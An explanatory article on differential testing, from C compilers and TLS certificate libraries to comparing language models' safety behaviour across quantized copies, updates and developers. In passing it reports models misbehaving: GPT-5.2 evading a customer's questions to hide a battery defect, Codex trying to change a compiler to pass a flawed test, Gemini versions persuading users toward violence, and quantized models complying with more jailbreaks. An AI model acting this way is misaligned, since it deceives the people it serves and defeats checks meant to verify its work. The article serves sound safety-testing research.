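# Using disagreement between language models to find safety failures

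## How comparing programs finds bugs without an answer key

In differential testing, a tester gives the same input to two or more programs that should behave alike and treats any difference in their output as a possible bug. Testers have used this method for decades on software that secures internet connections and on compilers, which translate source code into instructions a processor can run. The method needs no list of right answers, so it is useful when writing one would take a lot of work.

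Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, fit that description. Their developers want them to follow safety rules on any prompt, but nobody can write out the right answer to every prompt in advance. If two models answer the same prompt differently, one of them may have broken a rule. How far a tester can trust that inference depends on why it works for ordinary programs and how much of that reasoning holds for language models.

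### The oracle problem

A test oracle is any means of telling whether a test's output is right. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to a 1978 work by William Howden. It describes the shortage of automatic oracles as a bottleneck, because methods for generating test inputs have improved for decades but a person often still has to check the outputs. A script can produce a million inputs overnight, far too many for anyone to work out the right outputs by hand. A program that worked them out would amount to a second version of the program under test, with bugs of its own.

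Some failures can be detected without an answer key. Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of random inputs and watching for trouble. UW-Madison's *Fuzz Testing of Application Reliability* describes the classic form, in which a program fails if it crashes or hangs and passes otherwise, even if its response makes no sense. Using this crude test, Miller, Fredriksen and So crashed between 25 and 33 percent of the utility programs on every version of UNIX they tried, as reported in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*. The test would not catch a program that adds two numbers incorrectly and then exits normally.

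Differential testing can catch the wrong sum. The tester compares the program's output with that of a second version, written by a different team or in a different programming language. Barr and colleagues discuss this second version under the name "pseudo-oracle". If the two programs give different sums, somebody should investigate, because the comparison doesn't show what the right sum is.

### One test, from random text to bug report

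The classic account, *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998), draws on several years of testing C compilers at the computer maker DIGITAL. McKeeman names four difficulties. The inputs have to be good enough to reach deep into the compiler. Two compilers may differ and both be correct, which makes the difference a false positive. A random test that exposes a bug also contains a lot of irrelevant text. The programs being compared may run on different machines and operating systems.

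To improve input quality, McKeeman's team built test generators at seven levels. Each level's inputs pass checks that would have rejected inputs from the level before it.

| Level | Input | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random characters | Tests rarely got past the part of the compiler that splits text into words; one overlong line caused a crash |
| 2 | Random words, separators and spaces | One compiler crashed on the number `1E1000`; another could not handle too many leading zeros |
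| 3 | Syntactically correct C | One compiler rejected the valid expression `1==1==1` |
| 4 | C with correct types | Some programs compiled and ran, which gave the first interesting differences |
| 5 | C that obeys every rule a compiler can check in advance | Most programs ran, but many stopped early, typically on a division by zero |
| 6 | C that also obeys the rules while running | The team discarded tests that broke the C standard during execution |
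| 7 | C that follows a model program | Tests printed their results and looked more like code that people write |

A level 7 test begins as a skeleton, a main function with placeholders for a list of declarations, a list of statements and a list of print commands. The generator fills each placeholder by applying rules of C grammar, which it picks at random with fixed probabilities. The resulting program is typically 500 to 600 lines long and prints the values of its variables before it exits. It prints only a few digits of numbers with a fractional part, so that the comparison leaves out small differences caused by rounding, which did not interest McKeeman.

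A controlling program then copies the test into a folder for each compiler. A small script on each machine periodically checks its folder, compiles and runs whatever it finds, and puts the output in a second folder. No compiler has to run on another compiler's machine, so the compilers can run on different platforms.

When all the outputs have arrived, an analysis program sorts the test case. If DIGITAL's own compiler crashed or looped endlessly, the program saves the case. If a comparison compiler crashed or looped, the program discards the case, because DIGITAL had no interest in reporting other companies' bugs. If every run finished but the outputs differ, the program puts the case in a folder of differences.

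To filter out false positives, the generator wrote the same program again with a function call in place of each arithmetic operator. Each function checked that its operation was legal, for example that the program did not shift a number by more places than the machine's word has. If a check failed, the program had broken the rules of C, so C allowed the compilers to produce any result, and the team dropped the case.

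The failing program is still hundreds of lines long and nearly unreadable. A reduction tool tries 23 kinds of change, such as removing a statement or replacing a constant with 1, and reruns the test after each. It keeps the change if the failure persists and undoes it otherwise. The process often takes 10,000 or more compilations and usually ends with a few lines that show the same bug. A person then reads the short version and files a report unless the bug is a duplicate.

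Developers' time limits how many of these bugs get fixed. McKeeman found that developers with a backlog did not welcome a machine that lengthened it, and recalls the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare telling the group, "You cannot fix an infinite number of bugs one at a time." McKeeman therefore recommends the method mainly for software that is already good, where the programs agree on almost all tests and the few differences deserve attention.

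### Csmith and the programs that have only one meaning

The method's best-known success came thirteen years later. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) introduced Csmith, a 40,000-line generator of random C programs. Each generated program ends by printing a checksum, a single number computed from the final values of its global variables. The tester compiles the program with several compilers, runs the results and compares the checksums. If one checksum differs from the majority, the tester suspects the compiler that produced it.

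Over three years the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, 202 of them in the LLVM compiler and 79 in GCC. GCC's developers gave 25 of those 79 their highest priority, which blocks a release until someone fixes the bug. Every compiler the team tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

One example is a C function whose three lines set `x` to 1, set `y` to 255, and return the result of `x > y`. The correct result is 0, for false, but the version of GCC that shipped with one release of Ubuntu Linux compiled the function to return 1. The compiler did not crash, so a fuzzer that watched only for crashes would have missed the bug.

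Csmith is complex mostly because every program it writes must have exactly one meaning. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, operations for which it requires no particular result. Examples include following a pointer that points nowhere and signed integer overflow, where a calculation gives a result too large to store. The standard also lists 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where a compiler may choose any of several options and need not choose the same one each time. One example is the order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments.

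Undefined behaviour produces results that look like bugs. For example, the compilers of the time compiled `(x+1) > x` to "true", which it always is in ordinary arithmetic, but the same compilers produced the smallest integer when adding 1 to the largest. Together, these results imply that `x+1` is both larger and smaller than `x`. Neither result is a compiler bug, because the C standard sets no requirements for what happens when a signed integer overflows. If Csmith's programs had contained such operations, two correct compilers could have printed different checksums, and people would have had to sort the real bugs from the rest by hand.

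To avoid the problem, Csmith wraps arithmetic in functions that guard against overflow. It also tracks which variables each fragment of code may read or change, and discards a fragment if its result could depend on the order of evaluation. These safeguards reduce coverage, and the 2011 version generated no programs with floating-point numbers, strings or recursion.

The technique is still in use. *GapForge* (2026) ran a generator for 24 hours against recent versions of GCC and LLVM. It compared the same compiler at different optimisation settings, rather than rival compilers, and found eight crashes and four cases where the compiler produced wrong code without reporting an error.

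Regehr (2026), one of Csmith's creators, used it to test Claude's C Compiler, which an AI model wrote. He began with YARPGen, a newer generator that can predict what each of its programs should print and so needs no separate oracle. He asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to fix each bug he found. After 11 fixes, neither YARPGen nor Csmith found another wrong result in about 200,000 tests each. Codex made one serious mistake during this work, when it tried to change the compiler to suit a test that contained undefined behaviour. The test had not exposed a compiler bug, so Regehr discarded the attempted fix.

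### Frankencerts: comparing security decisions

A compiler turns one text into another. *Using Frankencerts for Automated Adversarial Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations* (Brubaker, Jana and colleagues, 2014) applied the method to software that makes a security decision, which is more like a language model deciding whether to comply with a request or refuse it.

When a browser opens a secure connection using the TLS protocol, the server presents a certificate, a signed file that ties the server's name to a cryptographic key. The browser must follow a chain of signatures from the certificate back to a certificate authority, an organisation it trusts to vouch for servers. If it accepts a bad certificate, it may connect to an impostor. Several independent software libraries perform this check, and all are supposed to follow the same standard, X.509.

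The team scanned the internet and collected 243,246 real certificates. Their generator then assembled new ones, called frankencerts, by taking each field except the key and issuer from a different randomly chosen certificate. It added up to ten random extensions, the optional fields that limit what a certificate can be used for, and sometimes flipped the flag for whether software must understand an extension. It gave each frankencert a new key and matched its issuer to the certificate above it, since otherwise every library would have rejected the chain before reaching the interesting checks.

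Csmith's programs have to be valid, while most frankencerts break the rules by design. The comparison still works because the standard usually defines the correct response to a bad certificate too, which is to reject it.

Across 8,127,600 frankencerts the libraries produced 208 distinct patterns of disagreement. The team read the source code behind each and traced them all to 15 root causes. Several were serious:

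- MatrixSSL accepted certificates in an old format, version 1, as if they belonged to certificate authorities. Anyone who held a valid version 1 certificate could issue a fake one for any website.
- GnuTLS had a similar hole, which came from a mismatch between two settings in its code. No real certificate in the collection triggered it.
- GnuTLS, CyaSSL and MatrixSSL did not check whether an authority's certificate gave it permission to sign other certificates.
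- Safari, and Chrome on Linux, warned only that a certificate had expired when its issuer was also untrustworthy. Many users click past the first warning, and the second problem is the one that exposes them to an attacker.

Brubaker and colleagues write that their method has no false positives, meaning that every disagreement reflects a real difference in how two libraries apply the X.509 standard. Some of those differences were harmless, because the standard leaves certain points to the programmer. Someone looking for security flaws would still count the harmless differences as false positives, and people had to read code to identify them.

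The majority of the libraries was not always right either. For one rule about which certificates may follow a restricted authority in a chain, most libraries rejected what the standard explicitly allows. Only GnuTLS had implemented the rule correctly, so a majority vote would have wrongly marked it as the faulty library.

### The inference in four premises

Yang and colleagues justify Csmith by reasoning that deterministic implementations of the same specification must give the same result on the same valid input. A specification is the document or standard that defines how a system should behave. With one addition, the argument has four premises.

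1. The systems implement one specification.
2. The input has one right result under that specification.
3. Each system is deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same output.
4. The systems do not all fail alike.

A difference between the outputs shows that at least one system has a fault, and agreement is some evidence that the outputs are correct. These two inferences do not need the same premises.

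The half about differences is almost pure logic. Let *s* be the right result for a given input. If one system returns *a* and another returns a different result *b*, they cannot both equal *s*. This step depends only on premises 1 and 2, and fails if either is false.

Premise 1 can fail even for two C compilers. The C standard leaves another 114 details up to each compiler, such as the number of bits in an integer. The Csmith paper therefore compares only compilers that handle the important details the same way. Premise 2 fails when a program has undefined behaviour, which led Codex to investigate a bug that did not exist.

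Determinism is useful in practice because it lets the tester reproduce a difference between outputs. Even without it, two different outputs cannot both be right if only one result is right. But if a system's output varies from run to run, the difference may vanish when the tester tries it again. McKeeman's reduction procedure, which reruns the test after every cut, would then remove the wrong lines. The tester also could not tell from a single run whether two systems really behave differently or one of them made a random error.

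This half of the argument does not depend on premise 4. If that premise is false, a difference between programs still reveals a fault, but there may be no differences to find.

Drawing a conclusion from agreement requires all four premises, and the conclusion is still weaker than one drawn from disagreement. Suppose two programs are each wrong on one input in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about one input in a million, and the comparison will still catch those errors unless the wrong outputs match. If the programs instead make the same mistakes on the same inputs, both will be wrong on one input in 1,000, and the comparison will detect none of these errors. Yang and colleagues never saw this kind of false agreement between unrelated C compilers. The other premises matter too. Systems with different specifications may agree on an answer that one of the specifications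 forbids, and a system whose output varies may agree with another system on one run and differ on the next.

Barr and colleagues call an oracle complete if it accepts every correct behaviour, and sound if everything it accepts is correct. An oracle that accepts whatever two systems agree on is complete when premises 1 and 2 hold, because two correct systems will then always agree. It is sound only if the systems never make the same mistake, which no tester can establish by comparing them.

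Agreement is also weak evidence about untested inputs. When Csmith had almost stopped finding bugs in GCC and LLVM, other techniques were still finding many. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) conclude that a generator stops finding bugs because its biases keep it from testing parts of the compiler, not because the compiler has none left.

Within those limits, agreement can be valuable evidence. In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to translate a C compiler from one proof language to another. They compared the translation with the original on more than 18,000 programs, at each of nine stages of compilation, and found no difference. They present this as evidence that the translation is faithful, and state that they have not proved the two equivalent. The comparison could not have revealed bugs that the translation inherited from the original.

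### Language models as systems under test

A language model takes a text, the prompt, and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The picking normally involves chance, so the same model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Premise 3 therefore fails in ordinary use. Barr and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in tests that compare several runs of one program. They note that checking for equality is usually not enough when the program's output varies, and that some testers use statistical methods instead.

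Two models can also give the same advice in almost entirely different words, so a literal comparison, like one between checksums, would flag nearly every prompt. For language models, a disagreement is therefore a difference between models' answers to the same prompt that is larger than a model's own random variation and that matters for the property under test. In a safety test, two different bread recipes would not count as a disagreement, but a recipe for nerve gas and a refusal would.

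Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for instructions on building weapons. Models also sometimes refuse a harmless request because it looks dangerous, such as a programmer's question about how to "kill" a process, which is called an over-refusal. McKeeman could count every crash as a bug because a crash is never the right answer, but a refusal is the right answer to some prompts, so a tester cannot tell from the refusal alone whether the model has made a mistake.

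A specification determines what counts as a bug. For a language model, the specification is its developer's published rules of conduct, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or the constitution that Anthropic has written for Claude. A safety failure is an answer or action that breaks the safety rules that apply to the model. These documents are mostly ordinary prose that takes judgement to apply, and each developer writes its own, so neither premise 1 nor premise 2 can be taken for granted.

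Most published comparisons of language models instead use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts for which someone has already written the right answers or a grading rule. Testers run each model on the set and rank the models by how often they are right. The answer key is the oracle, so a benchmark can include only prompts that have one. Differential testing can use any prompt, but it produces a list of cases to examine rather than a score. It can also distinguish models that score the same on a benchmark, because two models that each get 90 percent may fail on entirely different prompts.

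A tester can use differential testing to rank programs by treating the majority's output as correct. McKeeman suggested doing this for compilers, scoring each by how many tests it failed per million. The makers of a compiler that scored badly could then fix its bugs or prove the majority wrong.

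## Whether two models are meant to behave the same way

Language models have no common standard in the way that C compilers have the C standard, and some have no standard of their own. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, points out that training gives models safety policies that nobody has formally specified, and audits models against the rules they generate when prompted. What a difference between two models can prove therefore depends on what their developers wanted them to have in common.

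| Comparison | What the two models share | Who wanted different answers | What a difference can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model at two numerical precisions | Training, rules and, apart from rounding, weights | Nobody | Rounding changed the model's behaviour |
| A model before and after an update or fine-tuning | A starting point and most of the rules | The developer, for some prompts | The update changed the behaviour, on purpose or by accident |
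| Siblings from one developer | The written rules | Nobody, where the rules settle the answer | At least one sibling broke the rules, if they settle the answer |
| Models from different developers | Only the rules that both developers have adopted | Possibly both developers | Either a failure or two policies |

### One model at two precisions

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, set during training. Developers commonly publish each weight as a 16-bit number. To fit a model onto cheaper hardware, people round the weights to 8 or 4 bits, which is called quantization. For example, rounding shrinks Cloudflare's 27-billion-parameter model Clef from 54 gigabytes to 17. People who quantize a model want to shrink the file without changing the model's answers, so the premise that the two models are meant to behave the same way holds about as well here as it ever will for language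 models.

A compressed copy of a model is meant to behave like the original, but some of its answers still change. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) introduced the term "flips" for these changed answers. In most cases compression changed accuracy by no more than 2 percent, but as many as 13.6 percent of answers flipped in some copies.

Accuracy can stay level even when answers change, because some go from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, gave 31,275 public questions to Clef, a model that picks one option from a fixed list, and to four compressed copies of it.

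| Copy of Clef | Answers changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong | Net change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, Q8_0 format | 264 | 126 | 104 | 34 | −22 |
| 8-bit, FP8 format | 520 | 241 | 208 | 71 | −33 |
| 4-bit, Q4_K_M format | 1,000 | 436 | 430 | 134 | −6 |
| 4-bit, NVFP4 format | 1,502 | 762 | 560 | 180 | −202 |

The Q4_K_M copy answered six fewer questions correctly than the original, a loss of 0.02 percentage points, so someone who checked only accuracy would have judged the two equal. But their answers differed on 1,000 questions. Each question has one right answer, so at least one of the two was wrong each time they differed. Disagreement alone barely helps identify which one was wrong, because the original was right on 436 of those questions and the copy on 430.

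Flips are also a poor guide to where a model makes mistakes. *One Model, Two Precisions* (Khan and T, 2026) compared an 8-bit copy of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with lower-precision copies on 8,398 multiple-choice questions. It scored each warning signal by how often the signal ranked a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best measure of disagreement between copies scored 0.684, barely above the 0.682 for the 8-bit copy's own uncertainty, which requires no extra computation.

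This is probably because rounding mostly changes answers that were close to a tie. Clef-flash, a smaller version of Clef, gave its preferred option a probability below 0.7 on 16 percent of the questions, and those questions accounted for at least 86 percent of the changed answers in every compressed copy. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) found the same pattern in models that score which of two answers is better. It also tested a judge model, a language model used to grade other models' answers. A 4-bit copy of the judge changed 6.4 percent of its decisions while its accuracy moved by 0.07 points, so compressing a judge to save money also changes some of its verdicts.

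A few flips are harder to explain as near ties. Clef's NVFP4 copy changed 28 of the 19,233 answers that the original had assigned a probability of at least 90 percent.

Even an identical copy of a model can give different answers after a restart. When Blagojevich and Sunderland restarted the server software vLLM with the same settings, between 0 and 22 of 2,400 answers changed, depending on the model and format. Restarting another program, llama.cpp, changed none. They treat changes after a restart as a defect to fix. Changes after compression are a tradeoff in their view, because the operator chose to round the weights to get a smaller model.

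Compressing a model can sharply reduce how often it refuses harmful requests. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 combinations of model and number format. In nine of them, an automatic measure of text quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The largest fall was in a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. A difference that large is easy to interpret as unintended, because the original refused most of these requests as its developer had trained it to, and nobody compressed it to undo that training.

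Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with their compressed copies and had a judge model label whether each reply did what the prompt asked. The 8-bit copies got a different label from the originals on 3 to 10 percent of prompts, but the overall rate of compliance did not change measurably. A changed label on one prompt is therefore weak evidence that compression has made a model less safe in general, even if the new reply is a real failure.

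Two of Kaya's 4-bit copies did shift overall, in opposite directions. One became more likely to produce harmful content in one of the tests. The other, Llama 3.2 3B, complied with 34.8 percent of a set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), compared with 45.0 percent for the original, but it also refused more harmless requests written in a similar style. When Kaya replaced the rounding errors with random errors of the same size, the average effect was close to zero. The direction of the shift therefore came from the particular pattern of rounding, which nobody had chosen. In April 2026, researchers reported that a deliberate search can find inputs that a model refuses at one precision and complies with at another.

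A difference in behavior between a model and its lower-precision copy is good evidence of an unintended change. Either version could be the faulty one, because rounding may by luck have corrected an error in the original.

### Before and after an update

Developers release updates to change some answers. They fine-tune models for the same purpose, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. A bank might fine-tune a model to answer in the bank's tone. It would expect the wording to change on nearly every prompt, but would have no reason to want the model to refuse different requests.

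When questions have an answer key, intent is easy to infer, since no developer wants right answers to become wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive releases of open models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 points between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, but Llama 3.1 gave wrong answers to 277 (29 percent) of the 951 questions that Llama 3 had answered correctly. It must also have correctly answered about 260 questions that Llama 3 had got wrong.

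That figure probably overstates how much the update broke. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and the old version was right on less than a third of the questions, so some of its right answers were presumably lucky guesses. On school mathematics problems, where the models did write out their reasoning, the new versions in five updates failed on between 2.6 and 23.6 percent of the problems the old versions had answered correctly.

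Without an answer key, it is harder to tell whether a change is a regression. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) checked whether new versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3 still met requirements such as producing text that is easy to skim. GPT-4o became 48 percent less likely to produce skimmable text between two versions released three months apart. Large regressions were nearly twice as common for requirements that the prompt did not state. A user who relied on skimmable answers would call GPT-4o's change a bug, but OpenAI may have wanted fuller prose, and there was no document both sides had accepted that they could use to settle the question.

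Refusals are ambiguous in the same way. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less often than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model refused more. A fall in refusals may mean that the developer has corrected over-refusals, that the model has lost some of its safety training, or both. A tester has to read the prompts to find out. The developer may also have changed its rules between versions, in which case each model could be following the rules it was trained on.

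One comparison between versions did lead to a clear safety finding. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) measured how often models try to persuade users on harmful topics. Google changed the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro it offered to programmers twice during the project, so the researchers could compare three versions. On plainly harmful topics, such as committing physical violence, the rate of attempts varied noticeably between versions. The researchers reported this to Google, and the newest version they tested made such attempts about 50 percentage points less often in some categories. They did not need to know Google's policy in detail to recognize this as a problem, because no plausible policy would require more attempts to persuade people to commit violence.

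### Siblings trained on one developer's rules

Developers often offer several models at once, such as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus, and train them on the same written rules. If two of these models answer differently where the rules allow only one answer, at least one has broken the rules.

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusals vary less within a model family than between families, even across several generations and sizes. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) compared five models on harmful medical requests. At 16-bit precision, their refusal rates ranged from 10.2 to 74.9 percent, and that gap was larger than any change compression caused within one model. The order of the four comparisons therefore reflects what developers intended and also roughly matches how much the models differ in practice.

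A shared document is useful to a tester only if the models mostly follow it. *SpecEval* checks this by turning a developer's published rules into test prompts and having judge models, including the developer's own, grade the answers.

*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* reports a larger audit, which split Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable rules and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197. For each rule, Petri, an auditing agent that runs on a language model, created a scenario and talked to the model under test for up to 30 turns, trying to get it to break the rule. A judge model scored the conversation. Other models then checked each suspected violation against the document and confirmed or rejected it.

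Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke Anthropic's rules in 4 of 205 conversations (2.0 percent), and Claude Opus 4.6 broke them in 7 of 238 (2.9 percent). GPT-5.2 broke OpenAI's rules in 3.6 percent of conversations (7 violations) at a medium setting for how long it reasons before answering, and in 7.1 percent (14 violations) at a low setting. The difference between the two settings is small enough to be chance, but it illustrates how two systems with the same developer and the same rules could give different answers without anyone intending it.

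The rules do not always settle the answer, though. Semafor's *Anthropic's AI ‘constitution’ shows early promise in regulating models' behavior, researchers say* (2026) notes that some rules conflict, for instance when a model is told to lie and cannot follow both that instruction and the rule on honesty. Many of the remaining violations the audit found involved this kind of conflict, where a business had given a model a human persona and a user asked if it was an AI. If one sibling model keeps up the persona and another drops it, they may be resolving the same conflict in different ways.

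### Models from different developers

The audit also tested models against documents that their developers had not written.

| Model | Rate of violations, Anthropic's constitution | Rate of violations, OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.0% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.0% | 3.6% (medium reasoning) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.4% | 6.1% |

Each company's model does best on its own company's document. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which neither company trained, does worse on each document than the model from the company that wrote it.

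A "violation" by another company's model in this table may not be a fault. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should keep a business's private instructions confidential. Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed such instructions when a user asked about them. The auditors counted this as a violation of OpenAI's rules but considered it consistent with Anthropic's emphasis on transparency. Sonnet also refused to help market tobacco. Under the Model Spec, models should help with lawful business without moralising, while Anthropic's constitution leaves more room for the model's own judgement. The auditors attributed 3 of Sonnet's 11 violations to such differences between the companies' guidelines. Without those three, its rate would be 4.1 percent, close to GPT-5.2's 3.6 percent.

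Other violations are hard to defend as policies a developer would want. In one scenario, a business told GPT-5.2 to hide a known battery defect, and the model evaded a customer's direct questions about it.

Claude Sonnet 4, an older model that Anthropic had not specially trained on its constitution, broke the constitution's rules in 15.0 percent of conversations, the same rate as GPT-5.2. So GPT-5.2's high rate could come from OpenAI's different policies, from weaknesses that the newest Claude models no longer have, or from both. The audit could not establish whether Claude improved because of training on the constitution, better training in general, or a growing ability to recognise tests.

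These rates also do not come from differential testing. Petri adapts each conversation to the model it is testing, so the models did not all receive the same prompts. Claude models ran the conversations and confirmed the violations, which may have favoured models with similar training.

### Rules that developers have in common

One argument for comparing models from different companies is that the companies' rules overlap. For example, no major developer wants its model to help build a nerve-gas weapon. If one model refuses to help and another gives instructions, the second has failed under either developer's rules.

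There is some evidence that the overlap is large. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a multiple-choice test based on the paper's own constitution. Two models from other developers, a Qwen model and Google's Gemma, answered 240 of the questions without seeing the constitution. They chose the answer it favoured on 94.2 and 92.9 percent of the questions. Choosing from a list is easier than writing an answer, so agreement in ordinary conversations may be lower.

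The overlap is also uneven. *MedConstBench* (2026) gave ten models four different constitutions and scored their answers to medical dilemmas on four principles of medical ethics. Scores for beneficence, acting for the patient's good, hardly changed between constitutions, while scores for justice and for autonomy, the patient's right to decide, changed most. A tester could assume that all developers want a model to help a sick person, but not that they agree on what it should do when the patient refuses treatment.

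Anthropic's tests seem to rely on a similar distinction. According to *Constitutional Adherence*, a third-party summary of the company's published evaluations, Anthropic gives its auditing model a list of 40 areas where the constitution asks for something more specific than generally good behaviour. In those areas, a different answer from another company's model is weak evidence of a fault.

The assumption that two models share a specification is safest for extreme requests, such as those for serious help with weapons of mass destruction or attacks on water and power systems. It is also fairly safe for plainly harmless requests, because refusing one is an over-refusal under anyone's rules. It is much weaker for political opinions, human personas, confidential instructions, legal but harmful products, and technical questions whose answers could help either a professional or a criminal.

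Law is another candidate, since it binds companies whether or not they put it in their own documents. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* tested AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, in scenarios governed by EU law. On average they complied 31 percent of the time, and 44 percent when the instructions told them to follow the law. If the law is clear, a difference between two agents on such a task shows that at least one broke it. Agreement would be weak evidence that both complied, because two agents that each complied 31 percent of the time and failed independently would both break the law in 48 percent of the scenarios.

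Even a rule that all developers accept can have an unclear boundary. Two companies may both forbid help with chemical weapons and still disagree about how much to tell a student who asks why a pesticide is toxic. A tester can avoid that problem by using only blatant requests, but the best models rarely fail on those. In the constitution audit, neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor Claude Opus 4.6 had any suspicious conversations in the sections that cover Anthropic's absolute prohibitions.

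## How to tell that two free-text answers disagree

A tester can compare two of Csmith's checksums directly, but has to reduce two models' free-text answers to something simpler first. This can be a label for whether each model refused, a judgement of whether the answers mean the same thing, a score on a scale, or the probability that one model assigns to the other's answer. Each of these leaves out most of the text, sometimes including the part that contains the failure.

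### Refusal labels

The simplest measure labels each answer as a refusal or as compliance and flags the prompts on which the labels differ. A script can assign the labels by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) checked a list of 31 such phrases against human labels on 200 answers from 32 models. When the script labelled an answer a refusal, it was right 93 percent of the time, but it missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly indirect ones. If one model refuses in a stock phrase and the script misses another model's indirect refusal, the script will report a disagreement that does not exist.

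Judge models make fewer mistakes. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a judge model agreed with human labels in 95 of 100 cases on whether a model had complied. Even at that error rate, false disagreements can outnumber real ones when real ones are rare. Suppose two models differ on 2 percent of prompts, and the judge mislabels 5 percent of answers at random. The judge will give different labels to about 9.5 percent of the pairs that actually agree, so the tester will see about five false disagreements for every real one.

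Many answers fall between refusal and compliance. The two annotators in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) agreed on 97 percent of refusals but only 49 percent of partial refusals, so testers need written rules for these cases. For example, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts an answer as compliance if it gives the requested content after a disclaimer, and as a refusal if it stays on topic but leaves out the usable details.

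In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) used five labels instead of two. They ran 141 prompts about protein design five times on each of 19 models. In 47 of the prompts, the protein was a toxin or came from a dangerous pathogen. For three of the models, the table shows what share of the answers to those 47 prompts received each label.

| Model | Full help | Partial help with caveats | Indirect refusal | Direct refusal | No usable answer |
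|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova Pro | 96% | 2% | under 1% | 1% | under 1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 59% | 36% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 16% | 64% | 11% | 6% | 3% |

All three models rarely refused outright, so a tester who recorded only direct refusals would find few disagreements. But Nova Pro almost always helped in full, while Gemini usually left something out. Nine of the 18 leading models in the study refused fewer than half of these prompts and gave partial help on at least 10 percent.

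A refusal label also cannot distinguish between two answers that both comply. If two models answer a question about drug doses and one recommends a lethal dose, both answers get the same label.

### Equivalent meaning and scores

A comparison of meanings could catch the lethal dose. The tester can make this comparison with a model trained for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one statement follows from another. If each answer follows from the other, the tester treats them as equivalent. Gorbett and Jana (2026) tested a method of this kind, semantic entropy, in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*. The method draws ten answers from one model, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates how spread out they are across the groups. The result is zero if all ten mean the same thing.

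Judging whether two answers mean the same thing works best for short factual answers. Two long answers nearly always differ in some claim, so two good essays on the French Revolution would count as disagreeing. This method also doesn't identify which differences matter for safety.

Scoring answers on a scale restricts the comparison to one property. For example, a judge might rate how much usable detail each answer gives to someone planning a crime, and the tester would look first at the prompts where the scores differ most. One study of twelve models scored answers from 0 to 6 for how strongly they favoured a particular value. The tester has to choose the property in advance, so a scale for criminal detail will not reveal that one model made up a medical study.

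Answers that don't fit the scale can also drop out of the results. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) asked models to rate a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science numerically. GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 runs, but its average score covers only the runs in which it gave a number, so the model looks more willing to rate the claim than it was.

### When a model disagrees with itself

GPT-5.1 Chat's refusals also illustrate why one answer from each model is not enough. Suppose two identical models each refuse a prompt 80 percent of the time, and a tester takes one answer from each. The first model refuses and the second complies in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16 percent of comparisons, and the reverse happens in another 16 percent, so the tester sees a disagreement 32 percent of the time. Two identical models that refuse with probability *p* disagree in 2*p*(1 − *p*) of comparisons, which reaches 50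 percent when *p* is one half.

Taking several answers from each model and comparing the majority labels reduces this false signal:

| Answers from each model | Chance that the majority labels of the two identical models differ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 19% |
| 5 | 11% |
| 11 | 2% |

Comparing majority labels can miss real differences between models. If one model refuses a prompt 95 percent of the time and another refuses it 60 percent of the time, both have "refuse" as their majority label, even though the second complies eight times as often.

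A within-model baseline corrects for differences caused by random sampling. The tester measures how often two answers from the same model differ, averages this rate over the two models, and subtracts the average from how often the models differ from each other. If the models refuse with probabilities *p* and *q*, one refuses and the other doesn't with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). The within-model rates are 2*p*(1 − *p*) and 2*q*(1 − *q*), and subtracting their average leaves (*p* − *q*)².

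For the two identical models, subtracting the baseline gives 32 − 32 = 0 percentage points. If one model refuses 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, their answers differ in 68 percent of comparisons. The baseline is still 32 percent, so the result is 36 percentage points. The method also works with scores or judgements of meaning, because two identical models differ from each other exactly as much, on average, as each differs from itself across repeated answers.

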